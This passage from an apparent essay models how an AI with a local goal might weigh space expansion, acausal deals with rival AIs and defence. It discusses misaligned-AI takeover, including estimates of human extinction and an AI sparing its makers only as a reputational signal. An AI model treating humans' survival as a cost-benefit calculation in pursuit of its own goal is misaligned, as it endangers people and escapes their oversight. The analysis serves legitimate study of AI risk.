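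The promise is worth far more to A than to an AI with a distributed goal. Let q be the chance that an AI turns out to be the stronger of the two, and suppose that without the promise the stronger one takes everything. A's home then survives with probability q. If both sides keep the promise, it survives for certain. For an AI that wants as much territory as possible, let e be one star system as a fraction of everything at stake. Its expected share is q without the promise, and with it

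q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q + e(1 − 2q).

This is an improvement only if q is less than one half. If B expects to be the stronger side, it has no reason of this kind to make the promise, though it would give up at most one system by making it. Similarly, one reader of the story commented that an AI that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to half of it for certain.

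B must also keep the promise after discovering that it is strong. The Slate Star Codex essay on acausal trade discusses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor gives you $1,000,000, but only if you would have paid it $5 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for your $5. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss, being someone who would pay was worth almost $500,000 on average. An AI would pay if it followed the policy that would have been best before it knew the facts. By the same reasoning, a strong B would spare A. The analogy holds only if a stronger AI would have correctly predicted B's policy and rewarded it had B been the weak one.

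Older Brother then also demands that the newcomer spare every biological civilization that might one day build a superintelligence, and hide its engineering works from them. Older Brother will destroy any AI that has not promised this. The newcomer objects that beings who do not exist have no leverage, but gives in. The story offers this as a solution to the Fermi paradox. In 2114, a human-built AI tells a visitor that it was the reason aliens never came, although it had existed for only 60 years.

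This second promise would defeat A's main purpose in expanding pre-emptively, which is to stop rivals from arising. Readers of the story also found it less convincing than the first. An AI considering the matter already exists, so no promise can help bring it into being. Carrying out the threat could mean fighting a larger opponent for the benefit of strangers who would later compete for the same resources.

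### Cooperation between similar minds

Detailed simulation may be unnecessary if the parties think alike. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and cannot communicate. Each can either give every other player $2 or take $5. Whatever the others do, taking the money leaves a player $5 better off. But each player gets $38 if everyone gives and only $5 if everyone takes.

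The letter adds that Hofstadter chose the players because they reason similarly about strange problems like this one. Oesterheld argues that a player should then give, because giving makes it more likely that the others have too. Giving earns more on average if it raises the chance that each of the other 19 gives by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. The player's choice doesn't cause the others' choices, so anyone who counts only the effects of a choice will still take the $5.

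Oesterheld applies this to a universe, or a set of universes, so large that it contains many agents that reason alike but have different goals. If an agent advances other agents' goals whenever it can help them a lot while giving up little, it should expect similar agents elsewhere to do the same for its own goal. The help can be indirect. B might spare A, even though A can do nothing for B, because sparing A would be evidence that agents far away were making the paperclips B wants.

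A's local goal limits what it can get from this kind of cooperation, which otherwise looks ideal for a weak party. Oesterheld points out that nobody can benefit agents who do not care about the benefactor's part of the universe. A cares about one place, so almost every agent in a vast universe can do nothing for it. A would also have to be a cooperator, since Oesterheld argues that agents gain in this way only by helping other cooperators. A could qualify by using its spare matter for things that others value, but its safety would still depend on whether the particular B that reached its home reasoned in the same way.

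In another version of the idea, civilizations follow general norms instead of making separate deals. Those that will never meet could each work out which rules most others would accept, much as moral philosophers try to do. One candidate is respect for boundaries, which would include not entering someone's home without consent. Such a norm would protect A without a separate deal.

Logic offers a way for each party to rely on the others without an endless chain of simulations. Let x be the statement that they all respect the norm, and let □ mean "it is provable that". Suppose their rules of conduct guarantee that

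□(□x → x) → x.

In words, if they can prove that a proof of x would make x true, then x is true. This is enough to establish x:

1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true as well, whatever else is the case.
2. A proof of x could therefore be turned into a proof of "□x → x".
3. By their rules of conduct, that would make x true. So □x → x.
4. Step 3 is itself a proof of "□x → x", so by the same rules x is true.

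The result shows that the parties could trust each other if they all had such rules, but it doesn't give B a reason to adopt them. A powerless civilization would welcome a norm that protected everyone's home, but one that knew it was the most powerful would have much less interest in it.

### Predicting a stranger

The player in the prisoner's dilemma has a perfect simulation of the opponent's brain, while A knows almost nothing about B. A would have to guess B's goal, how B makes decisions and what B believes about A. Suppose A thinks a thousand kinds of B are equally likely, each wanting something different. To be worthwhile, a favour that pleased only one kind would have to bring back, if B were that kind, more than a thousand times what A put into it. A might avoid this by offering something nearly all of them could use, such as energy or matter, but B could seize those.

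B would have to predict A just as well, and distinguish it from impostors. An AI that planned to take the benefits of a deal and give nothing back would gain more than an honest one, and the two might look the same from a distance.

Accurate prediction would not give A anything to trade either. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* disputes what it calls a common assumption, that AIs which reason about each other in this way will be friendly to each other. It also rejects the suggestion that such reasoning would lead a paperclip AI to leave humanity a few stars. If B can predict A perfectly and sees that A will neither help nor harm it whatever B does, B gains nothing by sparing A. Even equal partners gain nothing by trading half a universe of paperclips for half a universe of something else if each could have made both equally well.

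Trying to predict B could also be dangerous. If an AI models a hostile superintelligence in enough detail, the model might manipulate the AI running it. The AI might also give in to threats that nobody has sent, because it has worked out that some distant mind would make them. Or it might decide that it is probably in someone else's simulation, and obey whoever it imagines is in charge. Not everyone who studies AI safety takes these dangers seriously. But in *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, the newcomer agrees to every demand its simulation makes, moments after carefully proving that the simulation is secure.

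A could reduce the danger by reasoning about B only in general terms and by deciding beforehand to ignore threats from minds it had only imagined. But it would then have to give up most of the detailed deals that acausal trade might make possible.

### Sparing the weak as a signal

Some people hope that an AI indifferent to its makers would still keep them alive, because other civilizations might later judge it by how it treated its makers. Destroying them would be irreversible, and might convince other civilizations that the AI was a ruthless neighbour they should attack or exclude. Keeping them alive could show that the AI was able to live alongside someone weaker.

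*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. This would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Ord's figure for a year's delay, about one part in five billion, is consistent with this. *Notes* also suggests that aliens might offer the AI something in return for keeping people alive. It puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover by misaligned AIs at around 25%, but describes the subject as very speculative.

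One in five billion is still about four galaxies out of 20 billion. A comment below the *Notes* objects that a slight preference for keeping humans alive might not be enough to make an AI give up even one galaxy. The AI would want something in return. Suppose observers who disapproved of the AI could deprive it of a million galaxies. Sparing its makers would then be worth a year's delay if it reduced the chance of that loss by more than four in a million.

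A would mind the lost galaxies less, but it would also worry about facing a rival. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. A comment there replies that even several AI guards for each person would take much less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

Sparing its makers is a weak signal that an AI is trustworthy, because it takes so few resources that untrustworthy AIs can easily do it too. Suppose half of all AIs are trustworthy, all of those spare their makers, and 90% of the others do so to appear trustworthy. An observer who finds living makers should raise its estimate that the AI is trustworthy only from 50% to about 53%. If it finds that the AI killed them, the estimate should fall to zero. Sparing the makers would therefore protect the AI's reputation more than improve it, and only if observers could tell what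 had happened. From millions of light years away, they might not be able to distinguish a thriving civilization from a staged one. Some observers might not care, because they killed their own makers.

If B is much larger than A, B also learns little that it needs to know from A's treatment of its makers, because that treatment shows how A behaves towards someone weaker. It might reassure B if B feared what A could become, but if B just wanted A's star, B would take the star anyway.

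The argument may help A more when it applies to B's own reputation. B may someday meet a stronger civilization, C, which could judge B by how it treated A. Suppose that destroying A would gain B one star but raise by one in ten billion the chance that C later took a galaxy of 100 billion stars from B. B's expected loss would be ten stars, so it should leave A alone. In terms of the earlier condition, A's survival would have a value g to B that B could not get by conquest. But this works only if B takes seriously the possibility that a stronger civilization exists and would learn of the attack and object to it. C might instead respect or fear B more for being ruthless.

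A could make discovery more likely by broadcasting its existence for as long as possible, so that others would notice if it fell silent. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that humanity do something similar by transmitting warnings to other stars, including some in Andromeda. An AI that later took over could not conclude that nobody else existed until light had had time to make the round trip, which takes 5 million years for Andromeda. Even then, silence would not prove that nobody was listening. B could never be sure that an attack on A had no witnesses, but it might decide that any witnesses were too weak or too far away to matter.

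## When is holding back cheaper than expanding?

Defence, threats, bargains, trade and expansion would all leave A with some chance of losing the structure. To choose between them, A has to compare how much each strategy detracts from the goal, how much danger it removes and how much it adds.

### What it takes to reach other galaxies

To sharpen the Fermi paradox, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out in *Eternity in six hours* how a civilization with one star could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. If such journeys are easy, probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies, not just our own.

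The plan begins with dismantling Mercury. A square kilometre of solar panels powers the first mining, and the mined material is made into more solar collectors, which power faster mining. If each round takes five years, the whole planet is dismantled in 31 years. Half its mass is enough to surround the Sun with mirrors half a millimetre thick. Fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects magnetically, then fire the probes, so each probe carries fuel only for braking.

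The payload is a 30-gram replicator that includes an AI and manipulator arms. Armstrong and Sandberg based this figure on seeds, since a one-gram acorn can build a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design that assumed much cruder technology. They assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power and that the launchers waste half of that. They plan for two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, where dust is more dangerous.

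| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Sun's output needed, 30 g replicators | Sun's output needed, 500 t replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |

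These probes coast all the way, and the expansion of space slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. At 80% of light speed, they travel about 7.6 billion light years from home. Olson gives a limit of 13.3 billion light years for the same speed, because in that model each newly settled galaxy launches new probes at full speed.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of the design. If the fission rocket's exhaust were 10% slower, the probe would need almost five times the launch mass. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade, and only about one probe in 31 would reach the farthest galaxies. By their own formula, if there were ten times as much large dust, one probe in 13 would still survive a journey of a billion light years, far beyond the Local Group, although practically none would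 reach the farthest galaxies. They nevertheless warn that this much dust would make even leaving the Local Group problematic. Dust is denser inside the home galaxy, so the probes might have to start from staging points outside it.

### Why the price hardly matters to A

A needs only a small part of this programme. Armstrong and Sandberg count about 1.8 million bright galaxies within a billion light years. Sending two fusion probes to each would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. Even the full six-hour launch uses about one part in seven trillion of the Sun's remaining lifetime output, and the 11,400-year version uses about two parts in a million.

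A also gives up almost nothing by using the distant galaxies, because it has hardly any use for them except as protection. The colonies would build their own factories and sensors from local matter. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) makes the same point as Bostrom, that the sender has to supply only the first probe.

People might still choose not to fund the first self-reproducing probe. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that a species whose members live for at most a few millennia has little interest in distant stars, and so no demand for probes that reproduce forever. This reason does not apply to A, which wants its structure to last indefinitely.

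### A rule for deciding

Let q be the chance that A ever meets a rival able to harm the structure. Let L₀ be the chance of losing the structure in such a meeting if A has not expanded, and L₁ the chance if it has. Expansion takes c away from the goal in resources, and it adds a risk r of its own. A should expand when

c + r < q × (L₀ − L₁).

Suppose q is 0.01, L₀ is 0.2 and L₁ is 0.05. Expansion is then worth 0.01 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.0015 of the goal's value. The probes use far too little energy to change the answer, so the choice depends on r, the chance that expansion destroys the structure in some other way. If r is more than 0.15%, A should stay at home.

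A q of 0.01 may be much too low. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill as saying that one could reasonably give a 90% chance that aliens will settle the systems humanity would otherwise have settled. It also quotes Toby Ord's reply that humanity is more likely to be alone in the part of the universe it can affect. With q at 0.9, expansion would be worth 0.135 of the goal's value, or 90 times as much as in the example. With q at 0.4, which fits Ord's view, it would be worth 0.06. Neither value of q comes from a model, but the difference between them matters less than how far both are above 0.01.

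The rule also assumes that expansion leaves q unchanged. If A's colonies make contact more likely, A has to compare q × L₀ with q′ × L₁, where q′ is the higher chance. In the example, raising the chance of contact from 1% to 2% reduces the benefit from 0.0015 to 0.001, and raising it to 4% removes the benefit.

### How expansion could endanger A

A's own colonies might become its rivals. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* recounts a warning from the physicist Frank Tipler, who proposed exploring the galaxy with self-replicating probes. The program controlling such a probe would need to be so intelligent that it might "go into business for itself" and treat its makers as competitors for resources. The same paper cites Chyba's suggestion that probes could evolve to prey on each other.

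Armstrong and Sandberg expect little evolution of this kind. Their probes fly straight from home to every galaxy and need only two or three generations to settle nearly every star, so errors have little time to accumulate along any line of descent. Hanson's colonists, by contrast, move in short hops, with a new generation at each stop.

But direct flights do not reduce the number of copies, and each copy is another chance of an error. At the earlier rate of one harmful error in ten million copies, sending one working replicator to each of 1.8 million galaxies gives a 16% chance that at least one colony goes wrong. With the benefit of expansion at 0.0015, A would gain from expanding only if fewer than one in a hundred of these failures led to the loss of the structure. If the colonies went on to settle individual stars, a single large galaxy would contain hundreds of billions of copies.

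A would also have little chance to correct a colony once it had settled. Olson calculates how many messages a colony and its home galaxy can exchange, each replying to the last, before cosmic expansion separates them for good. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, the number is about 70. By the same formula, a colony a billion light years away, founded by probes travelling at 80% of light speed, would have time for 15. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg says that people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate and might want to decide beforehand what should be true of all their descendants. A would have to do the same for its colonies. A colony that stopped caring about the structure might keep spreading past the limit A had set, while an obedient one stopped there.

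Preventing a rebellion could in turn require more expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a dissident group could flee so fast, and towards such distant galaxies, that nobody could catch it. To prevent this, a ruling group would have to get "police probes" to most of the universe first. If A stays at home and keeps all its parts under close control, it has fewer potential deserters. But its makers, or anyone else in its system with a launcher, could become the rival it fears even if there are no aliens.

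Expansion may also provoke others. Korhonen's warning that any fast starship could serve as a weapon applies to millions of probes at once. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) describes why replication itself might cause alarm. Carl Sagan and William Newman calculated that if a self-replicating probe multiplied exponentially, its descendants could convert the Galaxy's entire mass into copies within two million years. They concluded that any species intelligent enough to build one would recognize the danger. A neighbour who agreed with them might attack A's first probes on sight.

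That neighbour could already be close. Armstrong and Sandberg consider the possibility that an early civilization filled the region with hidden probes, programmed to stop anyone else from building their own, which would explain the Fermi paradox. A would disturb these probes by expanding, but might never do so if it stayed quiet. There is no evidence that such probes exist, but at q = 0.01 even a one-in-500 chance that a launch would trigger a fatal response outweighs the benefit.

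### The case for claiming territory early

A mistaken decision to wait may be impossible to undo. Wiblin argues that if settled galaxies are hard to conquer, a "cosmic land grab" lasting a few million years could determine almost permanently who owns what. A civilization that started late would find the good positions taken and could gain them only by fighting prepared defenders. Armstrong and Sandberg likewise find that an early start gives a civilization influence over a much larger region.

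*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* describes the "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis", the idea that other civilizations will claim most of the available resources whether or not humanity does. If so, territory that A leaves alone would not stay empty and could become a base for B. The essay doesn't test the hypothesis and focuses mainly on what it would imply for human priorities. It suggests giving early AI systems an active preference against colonizing space, which people could remove later if the systems remained open to correction. An AI with that preference would hold back even when expansion made its other goals safer.

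Armstrong and Sandberg describe how fear could start a race to expand. Each civilization might be happy to leave the universe empty but unwilling to let another take it. Each knows the others reason the same way, and that a precaution by one will look like an attack to the rest. They conclude that a civilization always minimizes its risk by "grabbing the universe first".

The word "always" is too strong, because it leaves out the danger that expansion creates. Suppose that A would face B only if B expanded, and let x be the chance that B does so. With the earlier losses, staying at home has a risk of 0.2x and expanding has a risk of r + 0.05x. Expansion is safer when

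x > r/0.15.

If r is 0.03, A should expand only if it thinks B is more than 20% likely to do so. If B reasons with the same numbers, both can safely hold back as long as each thinks the other is less than 20% likely to expand. If r is 0.0015, both will expand if each thinks the other is even 1% likely to.

Armstrong and Sandberg give a reason to expect x to be high. A civilization may contain many groups, and only one of them has to want to leave. Restraint across a whole region requires every group with a launcher, in every civilization, to hold back. A civilization fully controlled by an AI could do this more easily, but A would not know whether B was such a civilization.

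### The same premise protects a small holding

Strong defence makes it harder for A to claim galaxies late, but it also gives A less need to. If B would lose more than it gained by invading a neighbouring galaxy, A does not need a million galaxies to be safe from B. A also loses nothing it wants if B claims a distant galaxy and stays there.

Stronger defence reduces both L₀ and L₁, so the difference between them can shrink. If L₀ fell to 0.02 and L₁ to 0.005, expansion would be worth 0.00015 at q = 0.01, a tenth of the earlier figure. Very weak defence is also a poor reason to expand, because B could take the extra territory too. With L₀ at 0.9 and L₁ at 0.8, expansion would be worth 0.001 at the same q.

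A gains most from expanding if a large territory is easy to defend and a single star is not. With L₀ at 0.6 and L₁ at 0.05, expansion would be worth 0.0055. This may be close to A's real position, since A cannot scatter its one structure. The premise therefore supports keeping B at a distance, but holding the home galaxy would already put B's nearest base in another galaxy. A second galaxy would add much less protection, and the millionth would add almost none.

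Settling the home galaxy would take even less energy than reaching others, because the probes could fly more slowly. By Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket formula, a 30-gram replicator with a fission rocket would weigh about 0.4 kg at launch if it only had to stop from 10% of light speed. Launching one to each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars would take less than a second of the Sun's output. But if one copy in ten million had an error, about 25,000 colonies would be faulty, all in the same galaxy as the structure.

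### Policies between the extremes

A could store energy at home without expanding, since it would claim nothing outside its own system. If it put aside 1% of its star's output for a billion years, it could later use the power of ten million Suns for a year. With enough lasers, this would help it survive a sudden wave of projectiles, but it would do little against a large laser at the next star. The store would have a mass of at least a fifth of the Earth's if it were matter and antimatter, or about 60 Earths if it were the kind of fusion fuel Armstrong and Sandberg assume. It would have to be far from the structure, because using it so quickly could release waste heat as dangerous as an attack.

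A could also build the launchers and wait. Suppose again that B starts a billion light years away and spreads at 90% of light speed. Its frontier is 100 million light years away when A first sees it. If A then expands at the same speed, the two frontiers meet 50 million light years from A's home. If both expand at 99% of light speed, they still meet 5 million light years away, twice the distance to Andromeda. That is tiny compared with what A could have claimed earlier, but far more than it needs for a buffer. Waiting only postpones the decision to expand, and A avoids most of the risk in the meantime.

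Waiting works only if A notices B. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that anyone would see a single star surrounded by collectors in a distant galaxy, or the brief flash of a small probe braking. They think a civilization could colonize the cosmos discreetly almost as easily as openly. A might then get no useful warning from its telescopes at home.

A could send out probes that only watch. A sensor a million light years away in B's direction would give A about 10,000 years of warning of a frontier moving at 99% of light speed. But the sensors might have to be close together to be useful. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, X-rays from a fusion engine are detectable from only about one light year away. If A's sensors were no better, it would need at least a million of them to cover the space within 100 light years of home. Launching a million 15-tonne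 probes, even at 80% of light speed, would take about as much energy as the Sun puts out in 14 seconds. A could therefore build every probe at home and give none of them the ability to copy itself.

Watching isn't expansion as long as the probes can't stop B from settling. But sensors have to last, and a probe that can replace all its own parts can nearly reproduce. A could limit the number of copies, much as *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* expects people to want probes for nearby systems but not endless reproduction. A copying error could change that limit, however.

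A buffer of settled stars warns A of arriving ships and lets its forces there shoot at them. This is pre-emptive expansion on a small scale. In a zone of 10,000 stars, about 100 light years in radius, the chance that at least one colony is faulty is only 0.1% at the same error rate. News from the edge also reaches A within a century, so A can respond, which it could never do with a colony in a distant galaxy.

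Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes would deny territory to others without using it. They could remain unobtrusively in every galaxy and act only when somebody tried to build there. But they would have to find and destroy a 30-gram replicator at any of billions of stars, so they would need sensors, weapons and probably factories almost everywhere. A would still have to expand fully, but would leave the resources idle. It would gain little by doing so, since it had no other use for them, and its colonies could still rebel. B would still find armed machines everywhere it wanted to settle.

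A could delay some of these decisions even after launching, because a light-speed signal can overtake a probe. Ignoring cosmic expansion, A could call off a flight to a galaxy a billion light years away up to 10 million years after launch if the probe travels at 99% of light speed, or up to 250 million years after launch at 80%. Slower probes therefore give A more time to change its mind, provided they still respond to its commands.

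The choice between a buffer and wider expansion depends on how copying risk compares with the chance of contact. Suppose one in five failures leads to the loss of the structure. With one harmful error per ten million copies, the added risk is then 0.0002 for the 10,000-star buffer and 0.032 for one colony in each of 1.8 million galaxies. Suppose also that the buffer reduces the loss in a meeting with B from 0.2 to 0.08, and wider expansion reduces it to 0.05. A's total chance of losing the structure would be:

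| Policy | q = 0.001 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in one system | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| Settle a 100-light-year buffer | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.072 |
| Settle 1.8 million galaxies | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.077 |

With these invented numbers, staying at home is best if the chance of contact is below about one in 600, and the buffer is best above that. Wider expansion never beats the buffer, even if contact is certain. But if A could reduce errors to one in 100 million copies, wider expansion would be the safest choice when the chance of contact was above about 12%.
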